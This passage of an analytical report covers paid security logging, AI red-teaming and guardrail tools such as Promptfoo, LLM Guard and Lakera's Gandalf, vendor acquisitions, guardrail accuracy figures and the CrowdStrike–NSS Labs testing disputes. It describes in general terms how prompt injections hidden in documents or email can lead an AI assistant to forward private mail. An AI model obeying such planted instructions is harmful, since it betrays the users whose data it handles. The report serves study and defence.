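| Default retention | 90 days | 180 days | One year for email, file and sign-in records; 180 days for most others |
| Retention for ten years | No | No | With a further paid licence |
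| Speed of exporting records | Basic | Basic | About twice as fast |

A standard customer that discovers an intruder after eight months may therefore still have lost the earliest records of the intrusion, unless it has been saving copies elsewhere.

### Do the costs justify the charge?

Recording every opened email does cost money. A reader of Office 365 for IT Pros warned that log-analysis services often charge by the number of events, so a log that Microsoft supplies for free can still increase a customer's bills. A reply on the site estimated that MailItemsAccessed produces 30 to 40 events per user per working day, or 300,000 to 400,000 a day for an organisation with 10,000 users. Microsoft halted the rollout of the event in 2019, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Report MailItemsAccessed Audit Events* (2020) mentions speculation that collecting so much data would strain the email service.

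Customers' needs also differ. A law firm may want ten years of records, while a small shop may never look at them. If everyone pays the same price, the shop subsidises the law firm. Income from premium features can also fund better detection tools, which Microsoft might not build if it had to give all such features away.

These arguments support charging for long storage and analysis more than they support not creating the record at all. Microsoft's current tiers come closer to giving everyone the record and charging for the rest. Its decision to record the event for everyone and double the retention period suggests that it could afford to do so, though the announcement included no cost figures.

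The argument for letting each customer decide is also weaker when a break-in harms people outside the contract. Suppose a premium log would cost an agency 100 a year, reduce its own expected losses by 60 and reduce other people's by 80. The agency won't buy it if it considers only its own losses, even though the total benefit of 140 exceeds the cost. Those other people, such as anyone who has written to the agency in confidence, don't choose its licence and probably don't know which one it has.

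Other customers of the same provider benefit too. The State Department's purchase helped to protect 21 other organisations, few if any of which had bought the same logging. Each could have reasoned that another customer would pay for it. If the State Department had reasoned the same way, the intruders might have kept reading all the victims' email for much longer.

Wyden compared Microsoft's pricing to "selling a car and then charging extra for seatbelts and airbags". In CyberScoop's *Microsoft set to expand access to detailed logs*, he said the company's incentives were "to deliver insecure products and then upsell them on cybersecurity add-ons". The Board's findings describe a company that gave security too low a priority, but they don't show that Microsoft left this flaw in place to sell logs. Still, Microsoft was selling customers a way to detect failures that it was responsible for preventing,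 which weakened its financial reason to make the basic product safer. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told CyberScoop that charging for these logs undermines the "shared responsibility" model of cloud computing, in which customers are supposed to help defend the systems they use.

### Logs and filters in AI products

Companies that let an AI assistant search their email or customer files need similar records of who used it and what it opened. In 2024 and 2025, the large AI developers often reserved these records for their most expensive business plans, though they may have changed these terms since. Anthropic's Enterprise plan for Claude, announced in September 2024, added audit logs, among other features, to the cheaper Team plan. In July 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Enterprise customers a way to export time-stamped records of conversations and uploaded files to their compliance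 software. By contrast, Microsoft's standard audit tier by 2025 recorded when someone used its own assistant, Copilot, and which files Copilot drew on, but Microsoft charged by use for records of other companies' AI applications.

Filters were more widely available. OpenAI let all developers with access to its programming interface use its moderation model for free. The model checks text and images for material such as violence, harassment or encouragement of self-harm. Google built protections against content that endangers children into its Gemini programming interface, and customers could not switch them off. Amazon charged for its Bedrock Guardrails based on how much text they screened.

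Developers probably have more to gain from giving away filters than logs. If a chatbot produces abusive material, the public will blame the company that made the model, whichever plan the customer was on. A missing log mostly hurts the customer and the people whose data the customer holds. For example, a small clinic on a cheaper plan may be unable to tell patients which medical files a thief read through its AI assistant using an employee's stolen password. Those patients are in the same position as people who wrote to the Commerce Department.

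AI developers also withhold some products to prevent misuse rather than to charge for them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking that a general release could have helped attackers. That reason does not apply to a customer's own access logs, because letting the Commerce Department see who had opened its mail would not have helped Storm-0558 break in.

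## Promptfoo, LLM Guard and the sale of AI testing companies

Between 2024 and 2026, larger companies bought many of the start-ups that made red-teaming tools and guardrails for AI. Most of the buyers sell computer or network security, but OpenAI, an AI developer, agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo. Promptfoo makes a free testing tool that works on OpenAI's models and those of its competitors. Another free tool, LLM Guard, has changed owners twice.

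### What Promptfoo does for a developer

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading a team that built language-model products at Discord, a chat service. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster found that existing security scanners could not test for prompt injection or for chatbots making unauthorized promises to customers.

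A developer using Promptfoo writes a short file that lists prompts, models and tests. In an example from *Promptfoo* (Cankurt, 2026), the tool prompts an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model for the capital of France and checks that each answer contains "Paris". It also prompts both to explain quantum computing, and another AI model judges whether a non-technical person could follow each explanation. The developer can rerun the tests after every change to the application to see whether a new prompt has broken anything.

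For red-teaming, the developer describes what the application is for, and Promptfoo generates attacks for it. Promptfoo has 134 plugins, by Sacra's count, and each targets one kind of failure, such as leaking personal data or following instructions hidden in a document. Strategies determine how an attack is delivered. Promptfoo introduced one called Hydra in November 2025, according to its *Release Notes*. Hydra holds a conversation with the application and adapts to its replies. A grader, usually another AI model, then decides whether each reply counts as a failure.

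### The free and paid versions

Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* describes three versions.

| | Community | Enterprise | On-Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | Negotiated | Negotiated |
| Tests and comparisons of models | All features | All features | All features |
| Connections to AI companies' models | All | All | All |
| Red-teaming | 10,000 probes a month | Limit set by contract | Limit set by contract |
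| Customisable attack profiles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared dashboard and continuous monitoring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Support | From other users | Priority, with guarantees | The same, plus an assigned engineer |

A probe is one request to the system under test. According to Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits*, a scan with 50 test cases uses 50 probes, and each additional turn in a longer conversation uses another. Promptfoo blocks new scans by anyone who has exceeded the monthly limit until the count resets on the first of the next month. The limit is plenty for a check before each release but not for heavy daily use. A team that ran 400 one-message attacks every night would need 12,000 probes in a 30-day month.

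Promptfoo justifies the limit on the grounds that it pays for the computation that generates and grades many of the attacks. Semgrep had no comparable cost to justify moving its fingerprints. Most of the other paid features, such as dashboards and sign-on controls, are conveniences for large organisations. Customisable attack profiles are closer to a safety method, though free users can write their own tests.

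The free version's code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it with almost no conditions. But the code leaves out parts of the free version that run only on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists many such plugins, including those for harmful content, bias, medical and financial applications, and prompt injections hidden in documents. Hydra and several other advanced strategies also run only there. A user's copy of the program sends a description of the application to the servers and receives attacks. The user can read those attacks but can't see how Promptfoo's system produced them, and anyone who forked the code would have to build their own system. Only On-Premise customers can run all the plugins on their own computers.

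### OpenAI's purchase and what has happened since

OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on March 9 and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents. Promptfoo said on March 16 that it had joined OpenAI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose the price. Investors had valued Promptfoo at about $85.5 million in July 2025, according to Sacra.

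Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. Eight months earlier, Promptfoo had reported 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies. The earlier Fortune 500 count covered companies running the enterprise platform, while the later one may include any company where a team uses the free tool, so the two counts don't show that paying customers quadrupled.

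Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". In its announcement, OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project but did not mention rival models. Neither document said how long the promises would last.

So far OpenAI has kept them. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, recorded an MIT licence in June 2026, and Cankurt still listed one in November. Releases have continued. The notice for *github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* (2026) is dated January 12, and version 0.121.13 followed in late May. Promptfoo's monthly summaries of new features stopped after January, but its full release history is still on GitHub.

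Promptfoo has also continued to support models from OpenAI's competitors. *Anthropic*, its guide to using that company's models, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. OpenAI's staff or outside contributors were therefore still adding a main rival's newest models eight months after the announcement.

The project depends heavily on people who now work for OpenAI. According to Ecosyste.ms, the two founders' accounts had made about 62% of all changes to the code, or about three-quarters excluding the most active automated accounts. Five accounts could publish new versions to npm, the main public library for JavaScript packages. In the year to June 2026, 152 accounts contributed changes, but most of that year came before the sale. If OpenAI gave the founders other work, development could slow sharply even though the licence would stay the same.

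OpenAI also has a reason to keep the free tool working. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* gives November 30 as the shutdown date. Customers who switch to Promptfoo will keep their tests in files on their own computers rather than in an OpenAI dashboard, which should make it easier to try another company's model.

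Large customers can buy a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* prohibits them from using it to analyse or report flaws in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. A security company might add such a rule to prevent misuse, since the same scan can help an attacker. The rule also means an outside researcher who wants to examine someone else's AI software has to use the free tool or get OpenAI's permission. If OpenAI reserves its best new attacks for the managed service, a researcher using the free tool will have weaker tests.

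### LLM Guard after two sales

LLM Guard is a free guardrail that a small company called Laiyer AI released in 2023, also under the MIT licence. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) A developer places its scanners before and after a model. One scanner replaces names and card numbers in a prompt with placeholders, and another puts the real details back into the answer. A third uses a small AI model to estimate whether the prompt contains an injection. The scanners run on the developer's own computers, and anyone can download and test the small model.

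Protect AI, a security start-up, bought Laiyer AI in January 2024 and said it would extend LLM Guard and offer a commercial version with more features and integrations. It later sold a closed product, Layer, to protect AI applications in use, while LLM Guard stayed free. In April 2025 Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security vendors, agreed to buy Protect AI. It completed the purchase in July and put the start-up's technology into its paid AI security platform, Prisma AIRS.

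LLM Guard's version 0.3.16 came out in May 2025, between the agreement and its completion. No newer version seems to have come out by the end of 2025, so the free guardrail looked dormant then, although people could still download and run it. Palo Alto Networks could have resumed work since. A long gap between releases harms a guardrail more than most software, because attackers keep finding new ways to phrase an injection and the model inside LLM Guard dates from 2024.

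Palo Alto Networks had little to gain from updating a free alternative to its own product, and it could let the project become outdated without changing the licence. Semgrep's announcement of its licence change gave competitors a date and a list of grievances around which to organise a fork. When a project simply stops being updated, users may take a year to notice.

### The wider run of purchases

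The dates below are those on which the buyers announced the deals.

| Company | What it sold | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Automated tests and guardrails | Cisco | Network equipment | August 2024 |
| Protect AI | Model scanning, red-teaming and guardrails | Palo Alto Networks | Security | April 2025 |
| Prompt Security | Controls on employees' use of AI | SentinelOne | Security | August 2025 |
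| CalypsoAI | Red-teaming and guardrails | F5 | Managing and protecting web traffic | September 2025 |
| Lakera | Red-teaming and guardrails | Check Point | Security | September 2025 |
| SPLX | Automated red-teaming | Zscaler | Security | November 2025 |
| Promptfoo | Testing and red-teaming | OpenAI | AI models | March 2026 |

The security vendors want to sell these products to customers they already have. Sacra says a company with a Cisco contract can add AI security without evaluating a new vendor, and considers this a bigger threat to Promptfoo than the quality of Cisco's product. This is convenient for the customer, but it removes one of the few occasions when someone would have compared the tools. Buyers already struggle to judge quality, so bundling probably weakens the incentive to make a better guardrail.

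Independent suppliers are also becoming harder to find. Sacra suggests that businesses worried about OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo might turn to neutral alternatives such as Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security. Before OpenAI bought Promptfoo, Palo Alto Networks had already bought Protect AI, and Zscaler had bought SPLX. These buyers are neutral in that they don't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to sell leading AI models. But both sell protection, so they benefit when a test finds problems that their other products claim to fix.

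### Lakera's private attacks

Lakera, a Swiss start-up, collected attacks through Gandalf, a free online game it released in 2023. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password, and each level has stronger defences than the last. When a player enters the correct password, Lakera learns that something in that player's recent messages worked, without paying an expert to label them. The company could use the messages to train its guardrail, Lakera Guard, and it gained new examples whenever players got around a new defence.

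A competitor could copy Lakera's game, Gandalf, in a few days, but would then need millions of people to play it. This explains much of Lakera's appeal to investors, since similar code and engineers are easier to get than the same record of attacks. Lakera raised $20 million in July 2024. When Check Point announced its purchase of the company, it advertised Gandalf and a collection of more than 80 million attack patterns. Neither event shows how much of Lakera's value lay in the data rather than in its staff and customers.

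In January 2025, Lakera's researchers published about 279,000 of the players' attacks along with a paper on how to measure defences. Other researchers can use that sample to train and test their own guardrails, but they can't tell from it whether the unpublished attacks are harder or how Lakera Guard performs on them.

The security reason for keeping an attack private weakens once developers fix the flaw, but a collection of attacks may stay commercially valuable for much longer. A vendor could publish attacks after a delay, as Sourcefire did with Snort's rules, and still sell the newest ones. Old attacks also help competitors train their guardrails, though, so a vendor whose main advantage is its data has a reason to release less than safety alone would justify.

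Sacra similarly argues that Promptfoo's many users expose it to new kinds of failure, which the company then turns into plugins for everyone. Promptfoo's ordinary usage reports wouldn't be enough for this, because they leave out prompts and replies. But its servers receive both when they grade a red-team test, so the hosted service could supply this data. That would give OpenAI a commercial reason to keep grading on its own servers even if running it on users' computers became cheap.

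### Free tools from governments and large companies

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, doesn't need to earn money from its tests. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for writing evaluations, under the MIT licence. A researcher supplies the questions, the steps that the model may take and a way to score the result. The Institute gains when others use the same format, because it can then run their tests and they can check its methods. It has no paid version to protect, though it keeps some tests of dangerous abilities private. Its main risk is political, because a body funded by taxpayers has to follow government decisions. In February 2025 the government changed the Institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

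In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, a tool its red team had built to automate attacks on the company's own AI products. Because the tool already existed, publishing it cost little, and outsiders contributed improvements. Microsoft earns its money from software and cloud computing, and in 2025 it added an automated red-teaming agent built on PyRIT to its Azure cloud service. Researchers can use the free code anywhere, but Microsoft has an incentive to make it work best on Azure.

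In 2023, the researcher Leon Derczynski started garak, a tool that sends a model many known attacks and reports which ones succeed. NVIDIA now maintains it. The company mainly sells the chips that AI runs on, so it profits when more companies feel confident enough to deploy AI, whichever model they choose. This makes NVIDIA fairly neutral between developers, but it also gives the company less reason to pay for tests that might persuade customers not to deploy AI at all.

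Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. One AI model plays the user and any tools the target model can call in a long invented scenario, and another scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Petri has the same conflict of interest as Promptfoo, since an AI developer built a test for its rivals' models. In Anthropic's first trial, on 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied as the best behaved. Anthropic published the code and the 111 scenario instructions, so a sceptic can repeat the test with a judge model from another company, which few people could do with a hosted attack generator.

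These tools save researchers a lot of work, and none of the four funders depends on selling a better version of the test. They also make business harder for independent companies. Sacra argues that garak pushes Promptfoo to compete on reporting, collaboration and managed updates, because customers now expect basic scanning to be free. Such a start-up can charge for dashboards, collect private data as Lakera did, or sell itself to a larger company. The free tools that large companies fund may therefore be one reason so few independent testing companies are left.

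### When a developer owns its rivals' test

OpenAI owns Promptfoo, so the tool is no longer a third party when someone uses it to test an OpenAI model, and it belongs to a competitor of Anthropic when someone uses it to test a Claude model. The Next Web notes that developers, including teams at Anthropic and Google, adopted the tool on the premise that it belonged to no single vendor.

The crudest way OpenAI could exploit its position is to drop support for rivals' models, and the evidence so far suggests it hasn't. Biasing the tests would be harder to detect. Promptfoo's staff decide which attacks to write and which model grades the replies by default. If a user has set up an OpenAI API key, the program uses OpenAI's models to generate tests and grade replies unless the user chooses others. A model may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own, so a team comparing GPT with Claude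 would be wise to have both grade the results.

A more immediate concern is the information users send to Promptfoo. Users without their own key send its servers a description of their application, the attack prompts, the application's replies and an email address. A business that builds on Claude and uses Promptfoo this way is telling a company owned by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, what it is building and where it fails. There is no sign that OpenAI has used such data against a rival. Users can avoid most of the exposure by supplying their own models for generation and grading, but they lose the plugins that run only on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's claim that prompts "never leave your machine" applies to ordinary evaluations, and even those send prompts to whichever AI company the user is testing.

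Defenders can fairly reply that Promptfoo's code is open, so anyone can check how it connects to Claude, read the local tests and run the same saved attacks on two models. Those checks would expose a crude bias, but they wouldn't reveal an attack that OpenAI's staff decided not to write, or how the servers select what to send. A team can remedy that by running a second tool, such as garak or PyRIT, on the same application, paying for the computing and some engineering time.

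The founders also argue that OpenAI gives them more resources and access to research on how models work internally. This is plausible, because OpenAI finds weaknesses in its models before outsiders do and can more easily afford the computation that made the 10,000-probe limit necessary. But the benefit to the public depends on what reaches the free version. The four recent updates that Cankurt lists mostly add support for new models and services rather than new attacks. Four updates are too few to establish a pattern, and a larger free allowance or the release of the server-only plugins would be better evidence of a public benefit from the sale.

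For now, the conflict is tolerable for a developer who runs Promptfoo to find faults and can see every result, but it becomes more serious when someone else has to rely on the results. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised reports that would help businesses using Frontier meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". A bank could run OpenAI's agents, test them with OpenAI's tool and give its regulator a report produced by OpenAI's software. The regulator would need to know which attacks the tests left out, and the bank might be unable to provide that information.

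## Guardrail performance claims and who is able to check them

Companies that sell AI guardrails often advertise a single high score. F5, for example, quotes a security score of 98.36% from the testing company SecureIQLab. Few buyers can check such a score, and many of the people who could check it sell guardrails or work for vendors. Vendors of older security products have also used contracts and lawsuits to keep unwelcome test results from the public.

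### A test that always finds something

Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a contest in which people try to trick AI models, which has collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes how he thinks vendors sell guardrails. A company's head of security, worried about prompt injection, calls a vendor. The vendor runs automated red-teaming software on the company's chatbot and comes back with examples of it producing hate speech or giving customers bad advice. When the head of security asks what to do, the vendor offers a guardrail that it says will catch almost every attack, and the company signs a large contract.

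Schulhoff mainly objects that the customer learns very little from the test. Every current language model is vulnerable to some attacks, so the software will find failures in a carefully built system as well as a careless one. A result that the vendor would have got from any customer is no reason to think that this customer is in unusual danger. The vendor could make the test more informative by reporting how many attempts each failure took, what harm it could do and how similar systems performed.

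Schulhoff calls his account "somewhat speculative" and gives no figures on how many sales happen this way. But some vendors openly sell the test and the remedy together. Cisco advertises guardrails that configure themselves to block the weaknesses its own testing tool has found in a model. This is a sensible way to set up a guardrail, but it also gives Cisco a reason to find faults, a familiar problem with credence goods such as car repairs. A customer can hire one company to test the model, buy the guardrail from another, and then have the first company repeat its test. Finding separate companies has become harder since larger security vendors bought many of the independent testing companies.

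Schulhoff has his own commercial interests. He sells courses in AI red-teaming, a certification exam and private red-teaming engagements, and he advises companies to hire an expert or retrain their security staff. In February 2026 he added a correction to the article, saying he had mischaracterised CaMeL, a defence that restricts what an AI agent can do, and that the attack he described does not work against it. The mistake weakens his case for pessimism about safer designs more than his criticism of guardrails.

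He also argues that most companies don't need a guardrail. A chatbot with no access to private data or other software can't do much damage, he writes, whereas an assistant that reads and sends email might obey an instruction hidden in a message and forward private mail to a thief. He seems right about where the greatest danger lies, but he underestimates the risk from simple chatbots, since a customer may try to hold a company to a refund that its chatbot promised.

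### What "99%" leaves out

Suppose that a company's AI assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts a month and that 100 of them are attacks. Its guardrail catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a month, it produces:

Attacks caught: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

About 99% of the alarms are false because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, the company turns away 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 99 attacks. If employees instead review each alarm for one minute, they will spend about 168 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A bank whose assistant can transfer money might accept that burden, but a recipe website would not.

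A vendor that advertises "accuracy" may be telling buyers little. If one prompt in 10,000 should be blocked, a program that never blocked anything would be right about 99.99% of prompts.

The 1% of attacks that get through also matter more than they seem to, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is:

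1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones rarely are. Three hundred rewordings of the same idea may all fail for the same reason, while someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 300. The company can also lower the risk by reacting to alarms. Locking out an attacker after ten attempts would reduce the chance of a success to about 10%. But an honest user who sends 1,000 prompts would also set off about ten false alarms, so the company would need to look for suspicious clusters of alarms rather than just count them.

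A 99% score also depends on which attacks the vendor used. According to Schulhoff, vendors usually run a fixed list of prompts through the guardrail, and the people who wrote those prompts were trying to defeat other systems. The score is then weak evidence of how the guardrail would perform against an attacker who studies it. Schulhoff also argues that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test even a small part of them. That argument is weaker, because a random sample of attacks can give a good estimate of how a guardrail performs on the collection they came from. The estimate may not hold for real attackers, though, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

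A 2025 study that Schulhoff co-wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that most of the twelve published defences it tested were far weaker than first reported. A commercial guardrail may be stronger than these research defences, because a vendor can combine several methods and update them every week. It could also be weaker, and a vendor has more to gain than an academic from choosing an easy test. The study gives buyers good reason to ask how a vendor got its score, but they can't infer from it how a particular product would perform.

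### Protection as one layer among several

The vendors' best reply is that a guardrail doesn't have to stop everything. If it blocks most attacks, a company can deal with the rest through monitoring and strict limits on what the AI system may do. F5 reports that in SecureIQLab's test, adding its guardrail to its existing web application protection, which it designed mainly to stop attacks on websites, raised the score against AI-specific threats from 19% to 97%. The improvement is good evidence that such products need additional protection against AI-specific threats, but it doesn't show whether F5's guardrail is better than a competitor's.

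How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two guardrails each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% still do when they miss exactly the same attacks. Two guardrails trained on similar public examples probably miss many of the same attacks. A rule that stops an assistant from sending email outside the company fails for different reasons, so it should add more protection than a second guardrail would.

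Schulhoff replies that guardrails don't even discourage attackers. In his live contests, people kept going until they got through, though it sometimes took longer. But people enter such a contest to break the system, whereas a thief who meets resistance can look for an easier target, so the contests probably understate how much guardrails deter ordinary criminals. Schulhoff's other worry, that guardrails make companies overconfident, is harder to answer. A company that gives its assistant wider access because it has bought a guardrail could end up less safe than before.

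### Comparisons of commercial guardrails

It's often hard to tell whether two products are meant to do the same job. Zeltser (2026), in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, complains that categories overlap and that "the same demo can support multiple pitches". Zeltser and a colleague, Sounil Yu, have built a catalogue that sorts products by eight kinds of AI asset and six security functions. The catalogue can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but somebody still has to test the products on it.

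In April 2026, a Beijing company compared its own guardrail, DKnownAI Guard, with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reported that DKnownAI Guard came first. It caught 96.5% of threats and let through 90.4% of harmless prompts, wrongly flagging the other 9.6%. At that rate, the company in the earlier example would get about 96,000 false alarms a month. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer, because testers often include harmless prompts that look suspicious. A vendor's win in its own test is weak evidence that its product is the best, but the false-alarm figure is useful, and many advertisements omit it.

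Consultancies have less at stake in which product wins, although many earn money by installing the products they review. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) describes how the consultancy ML6 tested guardrails on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts. Cisco AI Defense did best, with an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines the share of attacks that a product catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a product with 84.5% on both would get this score. Products had the most trouble with frustrated users, people who expressed their intentions indirectly and ambiguity between languages. ML6 advises companies to test guardrails in the languages they will use. People in the industry complained to Schulhoff that vendors rely too heavily on results in English.

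Wavestone, another consultancy, tested guardrails from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, partly with Promptfoo, for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety blocked the most important attacks but did worse than Amazon's and Google's guardrails did on their lowest settings. At higher sensitivity, those two caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. A product's ranking can therefore depend on the setting the tester chose.

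Most products still have no public result from a neutral tester. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a list of 17 products updated in November, marks its own laboratory tests as pending for guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and F5, among others. The software group Mozilla.ai's page about *Lakera Guard* has a space for benchmark results but lists none. The few published comparisons tested different products with different prompts and scoring methods, so a buyer can't combine them into one ranking.

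### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

NSS Labs was a well-known independent tester of endpoint security, the software that protects individual computers. It ran public tests and rated products as "recommended", "neutral" or "caution". It didn't charge vendors to take part, but it also sold them private tests.

In April 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its endpoint product, Falcon, in private. CrowdStrike thought the results were wrong, and further testing didn't settle the disagreement. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike asked it to stop, but NSS Labs went ahead with a copy it had obtained through another company, Constellation. CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited customers from giving outsiders access to Falcon or carrying out "any competitive analysis" of it.

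CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10, 2017, and asked for an emergency order to stop it from publishing test results. A judge refused on February 13, and NSS Labs published the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. NSS Labs gave CrowdStrike's Falcon a "caution" rating.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware gave several reasons for refusing to block NSS Labs's report on CrowdStrike's Falcon software. The court found no trade secrets in the report, because NSS Labs had tested Falcon from the outside and didn't reveal how it worked. The court also wasn't convinced that NSS Labs had used confidential information from the private test. If the results were wrong, the court reasoned, CrowdStrike could dispute them publicly with its own evidence. It found that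 delay would harm NSS Labs more than publication would harm CrowdStrike, because products change so quickly that nobody would want old results. Finally, the court said the public had a strong interest in such information, and cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that restrict customers from assessing a product.

The ruling gives testers limited protection. The judge, who had only a few days and an incomplete record, didn't decide whether CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis was valid. The judge wrote that if CrowdStrike's allegations were true, it was Constellation that had broken the contract. A customer that reads this may well refuse to lend its software to the next tester. The Act might not help that customer either, because it covers standard terms imposed on individuals who had no real chance to negotiate, and large companies usually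 negotiate their licences.

The lawsuit continued after publication. In CRN's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report*, Vikram Phatak of NSS Labs said the company was "limited in what we can say" while CrowdStrike was suing it. NSS Labs' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Comparative Report*, from a later round of tests, lists CrowdStrike as unverified. NSS Labs had been unable to measure how well CrowdStrike's products worked, and advised buyers not to deploy them without a thorough evaluation.

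The two companies settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS Labs retracted the 2017 result and apologised, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). It said its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features enabled. If so, CrowdStrike had been right to complain, and the rating had misled buyers for two years. But NSS Labs made this statement as part of the settlement, so outsiders can't tell how much it was moved by the evidence and how much by the wish to end expensive lawsuits.

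In a post promoting its good results in other tests, CrowdStrike endorsed outside testing in general, writing that most organisations can't assess security products accurately and that "open and independent testing" is the only way to validate vendors' claims.

### The antitrust suit and the end of NSS Labs

In September 2018, before the settlement, NSS Labs sued the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers. NSS Labs accused them of conspiring to boycott it. According to Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*, the lawsuit also alleged that the vendors used their licences to restrict comparative tests by independent organisations.

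Much of the argument was about AMTSO's testing standard. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that NSS Labs objected to having to tell vendors in advance how it would test their products, which it compared to giving them the answers to an exam. But advance notice can also help, because a vendor that knows how a tester has set up its product can point out mistakes like the one NSS Labs later admitted making with Falcon. A tester could let vendors check the settings without showing them the attacks.

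AMTSO acknowledged that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the special antitrust treatment that Congress had reserved for standards bodies with a balance of interests. It pointed out that even a 70% voting threshold does not ensure real agreement if one group holds most of the votes.

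The court dismissed the claims in August 2019 without deciding that question. *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, reports that the court stressed that the standard was voluntary and that NSS Labs was free to ignore it. That freedom would be of little use to a tester, though, if every large vendor refused to cooperate with testers who ignored the standard. The court allowed NSS Labs to revise its complaint, which it did in October. NSS Labs then dropped the case on December 3, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's lawyers, so no court heard evidence on whether there had been a boycott.

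Both sides claimed to be satisfied. NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and vendors were working better with testers. An AMTSO board member called the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

NSS Labs had meanwhile removed the names of low-scoring vendors from the published results of its 2019 endpoint test, a new approach that its chief executive described as "promote, not demote". This made conflict with vendors less likely, but it also made the results much less useful to buyers, who could no longer tell a product that had failed from one that NSS Labs hadn't tested.

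NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. Former employees told SearchSecurity that it had been short of money long before then (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020). Some thought the antitrust suit had been unwinnable and had probably cost a great deal. They didn't know how much NSS Labs had spent on lawyers, so it isn't clear how far the disputes contributed to its closure. CrowdStrike had called it a "pay-to-play" tester. NSS Labs' group tests were free, but it also sold private tests to companies whose products it rated.

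### A new NSS Labs for AI guardrails

The NSS Labs name has since returned, with Phatak as chief executive, and the company now plans to test guardrails. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reported in March that NSS Labs had published a paper on how to test them, with support from F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. Such companies know a lot about real attacks, so it would be odd to design a test without consulting them. But they could also steer the method away from their own weaknesses, so it would help if NSS Labs published the comments it receives from vendors.

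In April, NSS Labs (2026) released a detailed method covering eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks and the misuse of tools by AI agents. NSS Labs plans to try hundreds of thousands of variations on known attacks. Vendors will not see all of the test cases in advance, which was a main point in the dispute with AMTSO.

NSS Labs will test each product only on features its vendor has publicly documented. It doesn't intend to name an overall winner, arguing that different products can fill different gaps in a layered defence. The testing rule is fair to specialised products, but a vendor might escape a bad result by describing a weak feature vaguely or not at all. NSS Labs could reduce that problem by listing the attacks it did not try on each product. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published results for any named guardrail.

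### Licences that forbid publishing results

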